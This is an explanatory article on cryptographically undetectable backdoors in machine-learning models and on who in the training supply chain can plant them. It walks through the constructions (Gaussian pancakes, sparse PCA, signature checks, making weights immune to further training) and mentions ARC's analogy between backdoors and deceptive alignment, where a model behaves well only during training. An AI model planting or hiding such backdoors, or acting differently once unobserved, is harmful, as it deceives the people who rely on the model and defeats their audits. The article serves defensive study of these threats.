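# Outsourced training, public model hubs and pretrained checkpoints as settings for planted attacks

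## What the claim says and who can touch a model before it is used

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. During training, software runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model so that it acts as the attacker wishes when a secret condition is met. The input pattern, or change to an input, that sets off the backdoor is its trigger. In an early example from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a road-sign classifier reads signs correctly, except that it mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign.

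Cryptographers have since proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) began this line of work in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) recently added to it in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In both papers, the attacker is the person who trains the network, so an organisation that trains its own models honestly may avoid this threat. The extent of the threat depends on who trains models in practice and how many other people handle them before use.

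### How a model is made

Goldwasser and colleagues explain the danger with the example of a bank that hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan decisions. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Here the input is a customer's name, age, income, address and desired amount, and the output is approval or refusal.

Someone has to choose the architecture: how many layers the network has, how large each is and what calculation it performs. In the basic design that Gu and colleagues describe, layer *i* takes the list of numbers *a* from the layer before, multiplies it by weights *w*, adds further learned numbers *b* and applies a fixed function φ:

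*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

The architecture determines the form of this calculation but not the values of *w* and *b*. Someone also has to assemble the data, which in this case is a file of past applications with the correct decision for each.

Before training starts, software sets the weights to random numbers. Without this initial randomness, networks tend to get stuck in poor configurations, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Training then changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to order the examples. Together with the initial random numbers, these make up the training randomness. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights.

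Many users skip most of this and fine-tune a checkpoint that somebody else trained, which means training it further on their own data for their own purpose. For the image classifiers of 2017, Gu and colleagues estimated that training from scratch took weeks on many processors, while fine-tuning took a few hours on one. Engineers may then compress the weights to save memory, and a compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip. The finished file is then copied to wherever it will run, often through a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models.

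Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, drew a finer map of this chain and marked 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor. Besides the data, the architecture and the training itself, their map includes the sampling of data into batches, the starting weights, the finished weights, several steps inside the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Who occupies these places depends on how the bank gets its model:

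| Stage | Bank trains in-house | Cloud service trains for the bank | Bank downloads a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The bank, or the open-source project it copies from | The bank if it specifies one, otherwise the service | The uploader |
| Data | The bank and any outside source of data | The bank supplies it; the service holds the copy it trains on | The uploader, except for the bank's fine-tuning data |
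| Starting weights and other random numbers | The bank, through software libraries that others wrote | The service | The uploader for the original training; the bank for fine-tuning |
| Training run | The bank | The service | The uploader |
| Fine-tuning, if any | The bank | The service or the bank | The bank, starting from the uploader's weights |
| Compression and compiling | The bank, with other people's tools | The service or the bank | The uploader if the file comes ready to run, otherwise the bank |
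| Delivery | The bank | The service | The uploader and the hub |

The middle column covers different arrangements. Quanta Magazine gives two reasons why an organisation might outsource training, and the client's control over the model differs between them. A bank with no machine-learning staff sends its data, lets the service decide the rest, and can only test the resulting model on new applications. If the bank has expert staff but too few computers, it can specify the architecture and training procedure and examine the weights that come back. This second case remains a standard assumption. One of the attack scenarios in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) has a victim with clean data and a chosen architecture who lacks only the computing power. A bank can also rely less on the provider by renting machines and running the training itself. Gu and colleagues mention an Amazon product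 of this kind, a virtual machine with the usual software already installed.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) groups users who download a model by how much of it they keep: some run the attacker's finished model, some train it further, and some discard the weights and keep only the architecture. Users in the last group would probably say they train in-house. The same paper describes copying model definitions from open-source projects as extremely common.

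Outsiders can affect even a model that is trained in-house. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control of source code, such as the random number generator and third-party libraries, separately from control of the training data or the model's parameters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) divides attackers more coarsely, into those who train the model and have full control and those who have partial control. A bank that trains its own model rules out an outside attacker with full control.

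### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues' formal definition compares two ways of producing the loan classifier. An honest procedure, Train, takes the data and returns a classifier *h*. A dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to change any application *x* into an application *x′* that is very close to *x* but gets the opposite decision from *h̃*.

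Snoogle runs Backdoor, delivers *h̃* and keeps the key. It can then sell what Goldwasser and colleagues call a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which small details to alter, perhaps the last few digits of the amount requested. When the bank tests *h̃* on applications it held back, it finds good accuracy, because applications altered with the key are far too rare to turn up in the test.

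The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the model can tell *h̃* from *h*. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell them apart even when given all the weights. Both definitions concern behaviour stored in the model. Malicious code packed into a model's files (embedded malware) is a separate problem, though it can arrive in the same download.

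Adversarial examples are different because they can exist even if nobody has tampered with the model. NIST defines them as modified inputs that make a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and Gu and colleagues compare them to "bugs in non-malicious models". *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, gives a mathematical reason to expect them. If inputs are made of *n* independent random bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, almost every input lies within roughly √*n* bit-flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. Real loan applications are not strings of independent bits, so the argument makes adversarial examples plausible for the bank's model but doesn't prove that they exist there.

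A backdoor and an adversarial example can look the same to the bank, since in each case a slightly altered application gets the wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues give four differences. First, an attacker can plant a backdoor even where the honest training method guarantees a model free of adversarial examples. Second, anyone may find an adversarial example, by chance or by searching, but using the backdoor requires a key. Third, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training, even when the trainer proves that it ran the prescribed algorithm. Fourth, a backdoor can work with a much smaller change to the input, on the order of *d*^ε for an input with *d* components and some small ε, compared with about √*d* for a naturally occurring adversarial example. With *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 compared with 100, ignoring constants.

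Bogdanov and colleagues observe that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the key's holder. Planting a backdoor therefore does not by itself give the attacker a power that others lack. Showing that the attacker has such a power requires a further proof, which they supply for their own construction.

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a borderline case, "natural" backdoors, in which a prominent feature of the training images works like a trigger. For example, adding a tennis ball or a pair of antlers to a picture makes the classifier get it wrong. Nobody planted these, so they are not backdoors under the definition used here. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also think that a planted backdoor with a large trigger is pointless, because an attacker could get the same result from an adversarial patch without touching the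 training.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) challenges the distinction more strongly. Any network that separates two classes must represent the difference between them somewhere, and the paper argues that the internal directions that do this are ready-made channels for a backdoor, which an attacker only has to identify. In the paper's attack, however, the attacker still changes weights after training to amplify the chosen direction, then computes a trigger that pushes inputs along it. So an honestly trained network may contain directions a backdoor could use, but it has no backdoor in the sense of the proofs until someone tampers with it.

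### The claim and its three premises

In its strongest form, the claim is that a theorem on undetectable backdoors does not count against a bank's classifier if the bank has an honest pipeline, even if detection is hopeless elsewhere. An honest pipeline is a training process in which every party follows the stated procedure and none plants anything. The argument is that the theorem describes what a malicious trainer can do, and this bank has no malicious trainer, so nobody ran Backdoor and nobody holds a key.

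The proofs show that a dishonest procedure can produce output resembling that of Train, but not that Train itself produces backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues limit their practical conclusion to classifiers "trained by an untrusted party". In *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, a press article reposted by the Indonesian university BINUS, Michael Kim, one of the researchers who proved the results, says the result does not mean that all machine-learning algorithms have backdoors, only that they could. In the same article, Shafi Goldwasser warns against blindly trusting a model "that you didn't train by yourself".

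The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues complicates this slightly because it also applies to honest models. Every network of the type they study, even one trained honestly, contains pairs of different inputs to which it gives almost the same output, and no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. A dishonest trainer has the advantage of knowing where the pairs are, which nobody knows in an honest pipeline.

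Honest training might also produce a hidden condition on its own. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raises this possibility in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, where the concern is a model that behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as ARC's own cryptographic construction, but finds a looser version, in which people cannot follow what the network is doing, much more plausible. That would be a serious problem, but the proofs about malicious trainers are not evidence that it happens.

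A claim that is true by definition does not help the bank much until it knows that nobody tampered with its pipeline. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, the bank cannot settle this by inspecting the model, because it cannot tell an honestly trained classifier from a backdoored one. It has to know the model's history. When applied to real models, the claim therefore depends on some mix of three premises: that the defender controls the training, that any other party involved is not hostile, and that the defender could detect a hostile party's tampering. The second and third premises are fallbacks. If the bank controls everything, it need not ask about anyone's intentions. If it does not, it can still be safe because its suppliers are not hostile, or because it would catch them if they were.

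Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) make the fullest published argument for the claim in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*. They call the malicious outside trainer an unrealistic threat because, they argue, outsourcing is rare in practice and a provider caught planting backdoors would irreparably harm its reputation. In their view, an attacker with privileged access to the victim's own training would mean a catastrophic failure of operational security. They give no figures to support these points, and their purpose is to turn attention to a different attacker, who contributes poisoned data to a shared collection.

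Other researchers adopt the premises without arguing for them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume the training environment is safe, whether it belongs to the organisation or to an outside service it trusts, and they exclude supply-chain attacks. This limit is reasonable for a study, but it puts the bank's own machines and a hired company's machines in the same category, and the loan example depends on the difference between them.

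The table above gives more reason to doubt *control* than any other premise. Control has to cover more than the data and the code the bank wrote, because in some of the proofs the attacker alters only the random numbers. A bank that checks everything else has not yet met the premise. However, researchers may also assume attackers have more access than they do. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of practitioners, found that access to training data and models is often restricted in practice.

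*Good faith* is more believable of some suppliers than of others. The argument from reputation is much stronger for a large cloud company with many clients than for an uploader on a model hub with a new account, and it does not cover a dishonest employee or an intruder at an otherwise honest firm. It also depends on the remaining premise, because a provider risks its reputation only if somebody can discover the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues make the same connection when they explain why an attacker would want tampering to be undetectable.

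The proofs rule out detection for the particular models and conditions they cover, so in those cases the bank cannot claim that it would notice a backdoor. Most backdoors that researchers have built come with no such proof. What a client who receives a finished model can find with the available tests, and with how much effort, is then an empirical question.

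## Proofs in which the trainer controls only the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues plant backdoors in two kinds of network by changing only the random draws, while the provider runs the agreed training program on the bank's data. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deeper networks. In every case, the attacker plants the backdoor in the first layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, based on digital signatures, requires more control because it adds new parts to the network.

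### The formal definition

In the formal version of the loan example, Train and Backdoor also receive a number *n* that sets the size of the problem, and both the honest classifier *h* and the backdoored *h̃* answer +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The altered input *x*′ that Activate returns must meet two conditions:

‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ γ and *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The double bars measure the size of the change, and γ is the largest change allowed. Now let *A* be any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It reads the complete description of a classifier and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every such test satisfies

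| Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] | ≤ *n*^(−ω(1))

The left side is the test's advantage over guessing. The right side stands for a negligible quantity, which in cryptography means one that eventually falls below 1 over any fixed power of *n* as *n* grows.

The definition compares two procedures, so it only makes sense once the client, such as a bank, has a particular Train in mind. It also describes what happens as *n* grows, so it gives no guarantee for a network of any specific size.

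### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap way to fit curved decision boundaries. The network has one hidden layer, and each of its *m* units computes one feature of the input:

φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))

Here *g*ᵢ is a list of *d* weights, one for each input coordinate, and the angle brackets mean multiplying each weight by its matching coordinate and adding the results. Software draws each of these weights from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws the offset *b*ᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ, and the decision is the sign of Σ*w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*).

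An attacker follows the same procedure except for the draw of *g*ᵢ. It first picks a key *s*, a list of *d* numbers that are nearly all zero. It then draws the weights from a doctored distribution in which ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is almost always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −7.5. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding *s* to the input.

Suppose that for one unit ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* = 0.1 and ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ = 7.5. For the original input *x*, the feature is cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81. Adding *s* to *x* changes it to cos(2π × 7.6), or −0.81, because the seven whole turns make no difference and the extra half turn reverses the sign. All *m* features change sign in this way, so the weighted sum and the decision do too. This works for any output weights, so the attacker needs neither the bank's data nor any influence over the training run.

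Each ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is only approximately a half-integer. If each is within τ of one, the total error is on the order of √*m* × τ. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps every input some minimum distance from the decision boundary, and they choose τ small enough to make the error smaller than that distance.

The doctored weights are ordinary Gaussian numbers except in the few coordinates where the key is non-zero. When the lists *g*ᵢ are plotted as points in those coordinates, they form thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, hence the name "Gaussian pancakes". From other angles, the layers look like a round cloud.

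The belief that no efficient test can find the layers rests on the presumed difficulty of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A tester receives many Gaussian points, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the numbers are random or were computed from the points. To compute a number, someone measures how far the point lies along a secret direction, multiplies by a constant, adds a little noise and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Dropping the whole-number part removes the trend that ordinary statistics would detect, and the noise hinders exact algebra. Keeping only the points whose numbers are near one half produces the pancake-shaped layers.

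Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that CLWE is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the backdoor works by contradiction. If the bank had an efficient test that caught the backdoor, anyone could install vectors of unknown origin as a first layer, train the output weights as usual and run the test to learn whether the vectors were pancakes. That would give an efficient quantum method for the lattice problem, which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

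In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic shared a new quantum attack that weakened part of lattice cryptography. The attack works on some structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not undermine it.

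Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key with 10 non-zero entries. It classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean network, and adding the key reversed 87% of its decisions. The other 13% did not reverse because the tolerance τ was set at 0.1, which makes the error term √*m* × τ about 3.5, far too large. Tightening τ to 0.001 raised the reversal rate to 99.8%.

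The researchers also ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the network's behaviour, and none of them separated the backdoored network from a clean one. The tests showed no difference between two clean networks either. This shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms, though the researchers took it as a sign that they were sensitive enough. Collins and colleagues themselves warn that networks this small provide no evidence about cryptographic hardness. In the proof, the difficulty of detection comes from the key's non-zero coordinates, and the key in this experiment had ten. The experiment is better evidence that planting this backdoor takes ordinary scientific programming and no cryptographic software.

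The key is also easy to discover, because activating the backdoor adds the same *s* to every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to recover *s*, and can use the backdoor from then on. Collins and colleagues add that a recurring offset might show up in stored logs of past inputs, even if inspecting the model reveals nothing.

### ReLU networks and sparse PCA

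The other construction uses ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Each of *m* hidden units computes ReLU(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) with Gaussian weights *g*ᵢ. The network outputs +1 if the average of these values exceeds a threshold, which is the only parameter that training sets.

The attacker picks a secret direction *v*, a unit vector with few non-zero entries, and draws each weight vector *g*ᵢ from N(0, *I* + θ*vv*ᵀ) instead of the honest distribution N(0, *I*). This gives the weights slightly more variance along *v* (1 + θ instead of 1) and leaves the variance in perpendicular directions unchanged. Adding λ*v* to an input activates the backdoor.

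Take a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, let θ = 1, and let *v* have 20 non-zero entries of about ±0.22 each. For a typical input of length 1, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ has variance close to 1, because the input has little to do with *v*. When a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ passes through a ReLU, the average result is σ/√(2π). The units therefore average about 0.40, and a useful threshold has to sit near that value. Now add 2*v* to the input. The variance becomes

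1 + λ²(1 + θ) = 1 + 4 × 2 = 9

so the standard deviation triples and the average rises to about 1.20, far above the threshold. The backdoor works in one direction only: it can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

To find it, a tester has to notice the extra variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and sparse PCA restricts the search to directions with few non-zero entries. Here the data are the 1,000 lists of weights, one for each hidden unit.

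There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose which 20 of the 1,000 coordinates *v* uses, and a tester who checked a billion a second would need around 10²⁵ years. A better test need not check every choice, but whether it works depends on the number of hidden units. The extra variance is spread over the 20 coordinates, which raises the variance of each from 1 to 1.05. With 1,000 hidden units, a variance measured from the weights is off by about 0.045 by chance, so the tester can't distinguish the 20 raised coordinates from the other 980. With 100,000 hidden units, the chance error falls to about 0.0045. The increase is then eleven times the error, and the tester can find the 20 coordinates with 1,000 short calculations, even though the number of possible choices is the same.

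Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state that researchers assume sparse PCA is hard when θ is small compared with *k*√(log *d* / *t*), where *k* is the number of non-zero entries (at most about √*d*) and *t* is the number of samples. In the example, a θ of 1 is only just below this expression for 1,000 hidden units, where it is about 1.7, and well above it for 100,000, where it is about 0.17.

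The assumption in turn rests on the apparent difficulty of a problem called planted clique. Among *n* people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then have secretly chosen *k* of them and introduced them all to one another, and the task is to tell whether this happened. If *k* is much larger than √*n*, the chosen people have noticeably more acquaintances than everyone else. If it is much smaller, nobody knows an efficient method. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) summarises the evidence that none exists: decades of failed attempts, and proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot do it. Researchers have also shown that a fast enough test for sparse PCA would solve planted clique. This is good evidence, but weaker than a proof covering all efficient algorithms.

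The ReLU construction does not meet the strict definition of undetectability. In the example, the squares of the million first-layer weights should add up to about a million, give or take 1,400, and the backdoor adds about 1,000 to the sum. If half of all networks were backdoored, a tester who set the threshold halfway between the two expected sums would be right about 64% of the time. That rate stays the same if the numbers of inputs and hidden units grow together while θ is fixed, as in the settings Goldwasser and colleagues use, so the tester's advantage over guessing is not negligible. Choudhary and colleagues assume only that the advantage shrinks towards zero, but even this requires θ to shrink too. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction in their 2022 paper as an illustration they did not try to optimise. "Undetectable" is too strong a word for it, although a bank could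 hardly reject a supplier's model on a test that is wrong more than a third of the time.

### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues compare the best adversarial example that an efficient outsider can find with the one the key provides, and call the ratio the backdoor's strength. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage over outsiders. The 2022 construction based on CLWE has a strength below 1, so an outsider can do better without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

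The formula for the cosine features makes this plausible. If an outsider adds a random vector of length 0.5 to the input, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ typically shifts by about half a turn, but the amount varies. Each feature's new value is then almost unrelated to its old one, and the decision is close to random. Anyone who can query the model should need only a few attempts to reverse a decision. The key in the Python experiment was more than twelve times as long, at about 6.3. When Collins and colleagues added a random fake key as a control in that experiment, 49% of the decisions reversed, which fits this account.

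The real key still works on the first attempt, which could matter to a loan applicant who gets only one. But at least in this network, it does not work with smaller changes to the input than a natural adversarial example needs, which Goldwasser and colleagues list as one of the advantages of a backdoor.

The ReLU example has a similar weakness. In a clean network, adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input raises the average from 0.40 to about 0.89, which is also over the threshold. This network responds mainly to the length of its input, so an outsider can raise the average over the threshold without knowing *v*.

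### Deeper networks with a frozen first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to give the key a provable advantage, and they do so for networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed table of Gaussian weights that compresses *n* inputs into a smaller number *m* of outputs.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
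- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Their backdoor does the opposite of the 2022 ones, changing the input considerably while barely changing the output. The key *z* is a list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and adding it to any input gives a second input with almost the same output. An attacker could use such pairs to make a system that compares images or documents treat different items as the same.

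To plant the key, the attacker picks a list of *n* signs, *z*, at random and then draws each row *a* of the first layer so that ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ is almost zero, within roughly 2^(−*n*/*m*) × √*n*. This probably leaves no obvious mark, because honest first layers tend to contain such a list anyway. In an honest layer, the chance that a given list comes this close to zero is about 2^(−*n*/*m*) for one row and about 2^(−*n*) for all *m* rows. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so on average roughly one works by luck. The attacker's method produces layers with many such lists slightly too often, and the main part of the proof shows that this distortion is small when *m* is much smaller than *n*.

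The result is a bound on the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage that any test can have, however much computing power it uses. The bound is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor. Hiding the backdoor therefore requires no unproved assumption about hard problems. The proof does need one, again about lattices, to show that outsiders cannot find a comparable pair of inputs for themselves. For a network with *L* layers, the guaranteed strength is of order

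2^(*n*/*m*) × α^*L* / (√*n* × *m*^(1/2 + ε) × γ^(*L*−1))

Here ε is any small positive number, α is the slope (commonly 0.01) that a leaky ReLU applies to negative numbers, and γ limits how unevenly the later layers may stretch different directions.

A higher ratio *n*/*m* improves both the hiding and the strength, at the cost of squeezing the data through a narrower first layer. The table leaves out the logarithm, the constants and all the factors that depend on depth:

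| | *n* = 784, *m* = 256 | *n* = 10,000, *m* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000, *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*/*m* | 3.1 | 10 | 100 |
| √(*m*/*n*) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2^(*n*/*m*) | 8.4 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2^(*n*/*m*) / √(*nm*) | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

At a ratio of 100, the strength is still about 10¹⁶ after including the omitted factors. Five layers with α = 0.01 reduce it by a factor of 10¹⁰, and γ = 2 reduces it by another factor of 16. The proof assumes arbitrary precision, so rounding is a bigger problem in practice. A key this strong requires sums that cancel to about one part in 10³⁰, but an ordinary 32-bit weight holds only about seven significant digits.

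The logarithm matters more for the hiding, since it raises 0.10 to about 0.21, and the constant is unknown. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple test comes close to the bound by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, as in the ReLU example. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, there are again a million weights and the sum typically varies by 1,400 by chance, but this backdoor lowers it by only about 100. If half the networks were backdoored, the tester would be right about 51% of the time. A client with one network learns almost nothing from the test. A supplier who planted such backdoors in thousands of networks would take more of a risk, because an auditor who pooled the sums could see the shortfall.

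The researchers also built a working example with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turned each 784-pixel picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the three constraints and still learn something useful. Adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot changed the picture visibly, but its embedding stayed much closer to the original's than the embedding of another random boot was.

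The first column of the table describes this network. Its first layer has 256 outputs, and the ratio is only about 3. At that size, the theorem guarantees neither good hiding nor a strength above 1. Bogdanov and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave the statistical distance for concrete settings to future work.

The researchers tested strength separately on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted key brought the output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best list found by three search methods. But these keys were much stronger than the theorem allows for layers of that shape, so its guarantee of statistical hiding no longer applied. The researchers think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the keys. They report the result of a standard test for Gaussian numbers on only one layer, where it found nothing unusual.

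### Which networks the proofs cover

Random first layers that stay fixed are a real technique, but most networks in use adjust all their weights during training. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the 2022 architectures bear little resemblance to deployed ones, and they explain why the proofs need them. When the honest weights come from a known random distribution, "clean" has an exact meaning, and the attacker has a precise target to imitate. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights in an ordinary trained network. (They propose a different definition for attacks on pretrained classifiers.)

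The later result allows many layers, but no layer after the first may have fewer outputs than inputs, because a layer that compresses its input must map some distant points close together. An ordinary classifier breaks this rule when it reduces a long list of numbers to a few categories, which is why the Fashion-MNIST network produces embeddings instead. Standard ReLU units are also ruled out, because they map distant points together by turning all negative numbers into zero. The bank's loan classifier would not qualify, and its applications would also have too few fields for the first layer's compression to hide anything.

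When a network is trained end to end, whether the backdoor stays hidden is a separate question from whether it keeps working. If no efficient test can distinguish the doctored starting weights from honest ones, none can distinguish the resulting trained networks, because a tester could otherwise run the training and use the result to judge the starting weights. The statistical bound also carries over, because processing two distributions identically cannot make them easier to distinguish.

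However, the trigger may not survive training. In the Fourier network, it depends on every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ staying near a half-integer, and a drift of 0.25 is enough to stop a feature from reversing. The key of Bogdanov and colleagues depends on much more precise cancellation. Training is not designed to preserve either condition. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can persist through gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method. Collins and colleagues did not test this.

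If a bank uses a frozen random layer, the attacker in the Fourier construction needs only to know the shape of the network and supply the Gaussian draws. A compromised software library could therefore plant the backdoor while the bank ran everything else honestly on its own machines. None of these proofs shows that tampered random numbers alone would produce a working backdoor if the bank trains every layer.

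## Proofs in which the supplier alters the finished weights

A supplier who hands over a finished model can change anything in it after training ends, so a planted trigger doesn't have to survive further training, as the triggers in the random-number attacks did. But the weights of an ordinary trained network follow no known distribution that the supplier could imitate to hide the changes.

### A signature check beside the classifier

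The most general construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, works on any classifier and does not require the training data. In a signature scheme, the owner uses a private key to compute a signature (a string of bits) for each message, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check it. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

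In a simpler version, the attacker divides the numbers in an input into *n* groups and picks a secret password of *n* bits. An extra part of the network checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers and compares the resulting pattern with the password. An input matches by chance with probability 2^(−*n*), and the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone can read the password by inspecting the network, and someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out.

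A signature removes the second weakness. The attacker treats each input as three parts: *w*, which is most of the application; *y*, a single bit that holds the decision the attacker wants; and σ, a stretch of *n* bits with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is then

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)^*y* if σ is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise

To get a customer's loan approved, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, signs the application with its private key and writes the signature into the σ positions, which changes at most *n* + 1 bits. On every input without a valid signature, *h̃* gives the same answer as the honest classifier *h*. Finding even one input on which the two differ would require forging a signature, so the bank's accuracy tests give the same results for both. This holds even if the bank has the complete file. The proof assumes only that one-way functions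 (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

The input needs room for the signature. One widely used kind of signature takes 512 bits, far more than a customer could change unnoticed in a loan application with a dozen fields. The example about the last few digits of the loan amount therefore doesn't fit this construction well. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has enough room, because it has 3,072 colour values and changing the lowest bit of each is invisible to the eye.

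Seeing triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone else use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability and define it by comparing two outsiders, one who has only the model and one who can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second outsider's chance of producing a new adversarial example is at most negligibly higher than the first's. The definition has to be comparative because the classifier may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find.

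The proof has two cases. If the second outsider's new example carries a valid signature, that outsider has forged one, which the scheme rules out. If it carries no valid signature, the triggered inputs gave no real help, because the first outsider could have made equivalent ones by generating its own pair of keys, swapping its public key into the model and signing whatever it wanted. Snoogle's customers therefore could not resell this backdoor. They could resell the one in the Fourier network, where seeing one input before and after the backdoor is applied reveals the whole key.

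*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the attack for image classifiers. The attacker signs a message containing a text of their choice and the image's true label, then writes the message and signature into the lowest bits of pixels at fixed positions. A decoder reads them out, and a checker verifies the signature. If it is valid, the program swaps the classifier's top score with the score of another class. The decoder and checker form a separate block beside the network, so the attack does not affect the classifier's own training or accuracy.

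Anyone who opens the delivered program can see that block, so the construction is only black-box undetectable. A supplier can hide the check a little better by building it from network units. With lattice-based signatures, the check needs only four layers, so it adds no depth to a classifier that already has four. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a network would look more natural, but they have no proof that the check is hidden. A bank that inspects the weights might recognise the check and remove it, even though it could never produce a signature that passes it.

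The guarantee therefore matters most to a client who sends its applications to the supplier's servers and never receives the weights. A dishonest supplier could then put the signature check in ordinary server code and leave the network untouched, and the theorem implies that no amount of querying would reveal the check.

### Surviving further training

A bank that does receive the file might train the model a little more to try to disable the backdoor. This should fail against the signature construction. Further training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. On inputs without a valid signature, the checker's final unit is switched off, so small changes to the checker's weights do not affect the output. Training therefore does not change them, while the rest of the classifier trains normally. The bank cannot make a validly signed input to include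 in its training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent. The attacker combines three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't affect the result either. Every derivative of the output with respect to the weights is therefore exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged, whatever data the bank uses. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

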